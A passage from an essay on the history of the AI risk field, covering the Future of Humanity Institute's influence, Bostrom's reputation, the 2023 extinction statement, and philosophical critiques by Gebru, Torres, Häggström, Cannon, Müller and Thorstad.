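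The damage to Bostrom's reputation seems to have done little harm to the subject of AI risk. Less than five months after his apology, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By then the subject had many better-known supporters. A similar scandal in 2012, when the subject depended on a few people, might have set it back by years.

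### Later histories and the journals

Ough thinks that without FHI, people would still have created the field of AI governance, but they would have recognised the danger later and had fewer trained people to deal with it. He points to former members of the institute such as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who later helped to develop the method of training language models on human feedback, and Owain Evans, who with two research scholars produced a widely used test of whether models tell the truth.

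These examples are impressive, but they show that FHI gave able people time and good colleagues, which is different from making the subject more respectable. Some of these people might have worked on AI risk anyway. Christiano and Evans both signed the 2015 letter as graduate students at other universities.

Ough also raises the possibility that Bostrom made some people too eager. Sam Altman, who had warmly praised *Superintelligence*, went on to lead OpenAI. He might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Price wanted reputation to make people take a danger seriously, but someone convinced that superintelligence is possible may also decide to build it.

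Many of the people who write the field's history work in it. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call the field "AI existential safety". All three have worked at Cambridge, and Clarke had moved to an organisation that grew out of FHI. Their careers are evidence that the philosophers' institutions created jobs, which may have mattered more to young researchers than anyone's reputation.

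According to Häggström, a 2024 history by the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traces AI safety to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and links those movements to eugenics and racism. Torres has argued that people who call for caution therefore share roots with those who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible, and will join them once they think it is safe. Häggström calls this "grievance archaeology" and accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting the end off a quotation from Hinton.

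Gebru and Torres are right about much of the intellectual history, since Bostrom did develop his ideas among the extropians. That association makes his arguments easier to dismiss because, as Price pointed out, people judge a subject by who is associated with it, but it doesn't show that the arguments are bad.

Philosophy journals have taken up AI risk slowly, and critics have written much of what they have published. In 2021 *Ratio* published a paper by Michael Cannon and Müller, one of the five philosophers among the letter's early signatories. They argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to work out that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. Häggström replied that this confuses facts with values. Chalmers had described a similar disagreement, between Hume and Kant, in 2010, but it took more than a decade to get this kind of attention.

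Since 2023, Thorstad has published objections in philosophy journals to the intelligence explosion and to the calculations about future lives. Price could reasonably count such criticism as a success, because he had asked only for a hearing. But Thorstad was also responding to the large sums that effective altruists were by then spending on AI risk, and that much money would have attracted critics regardless of who had first made the subject respectable.
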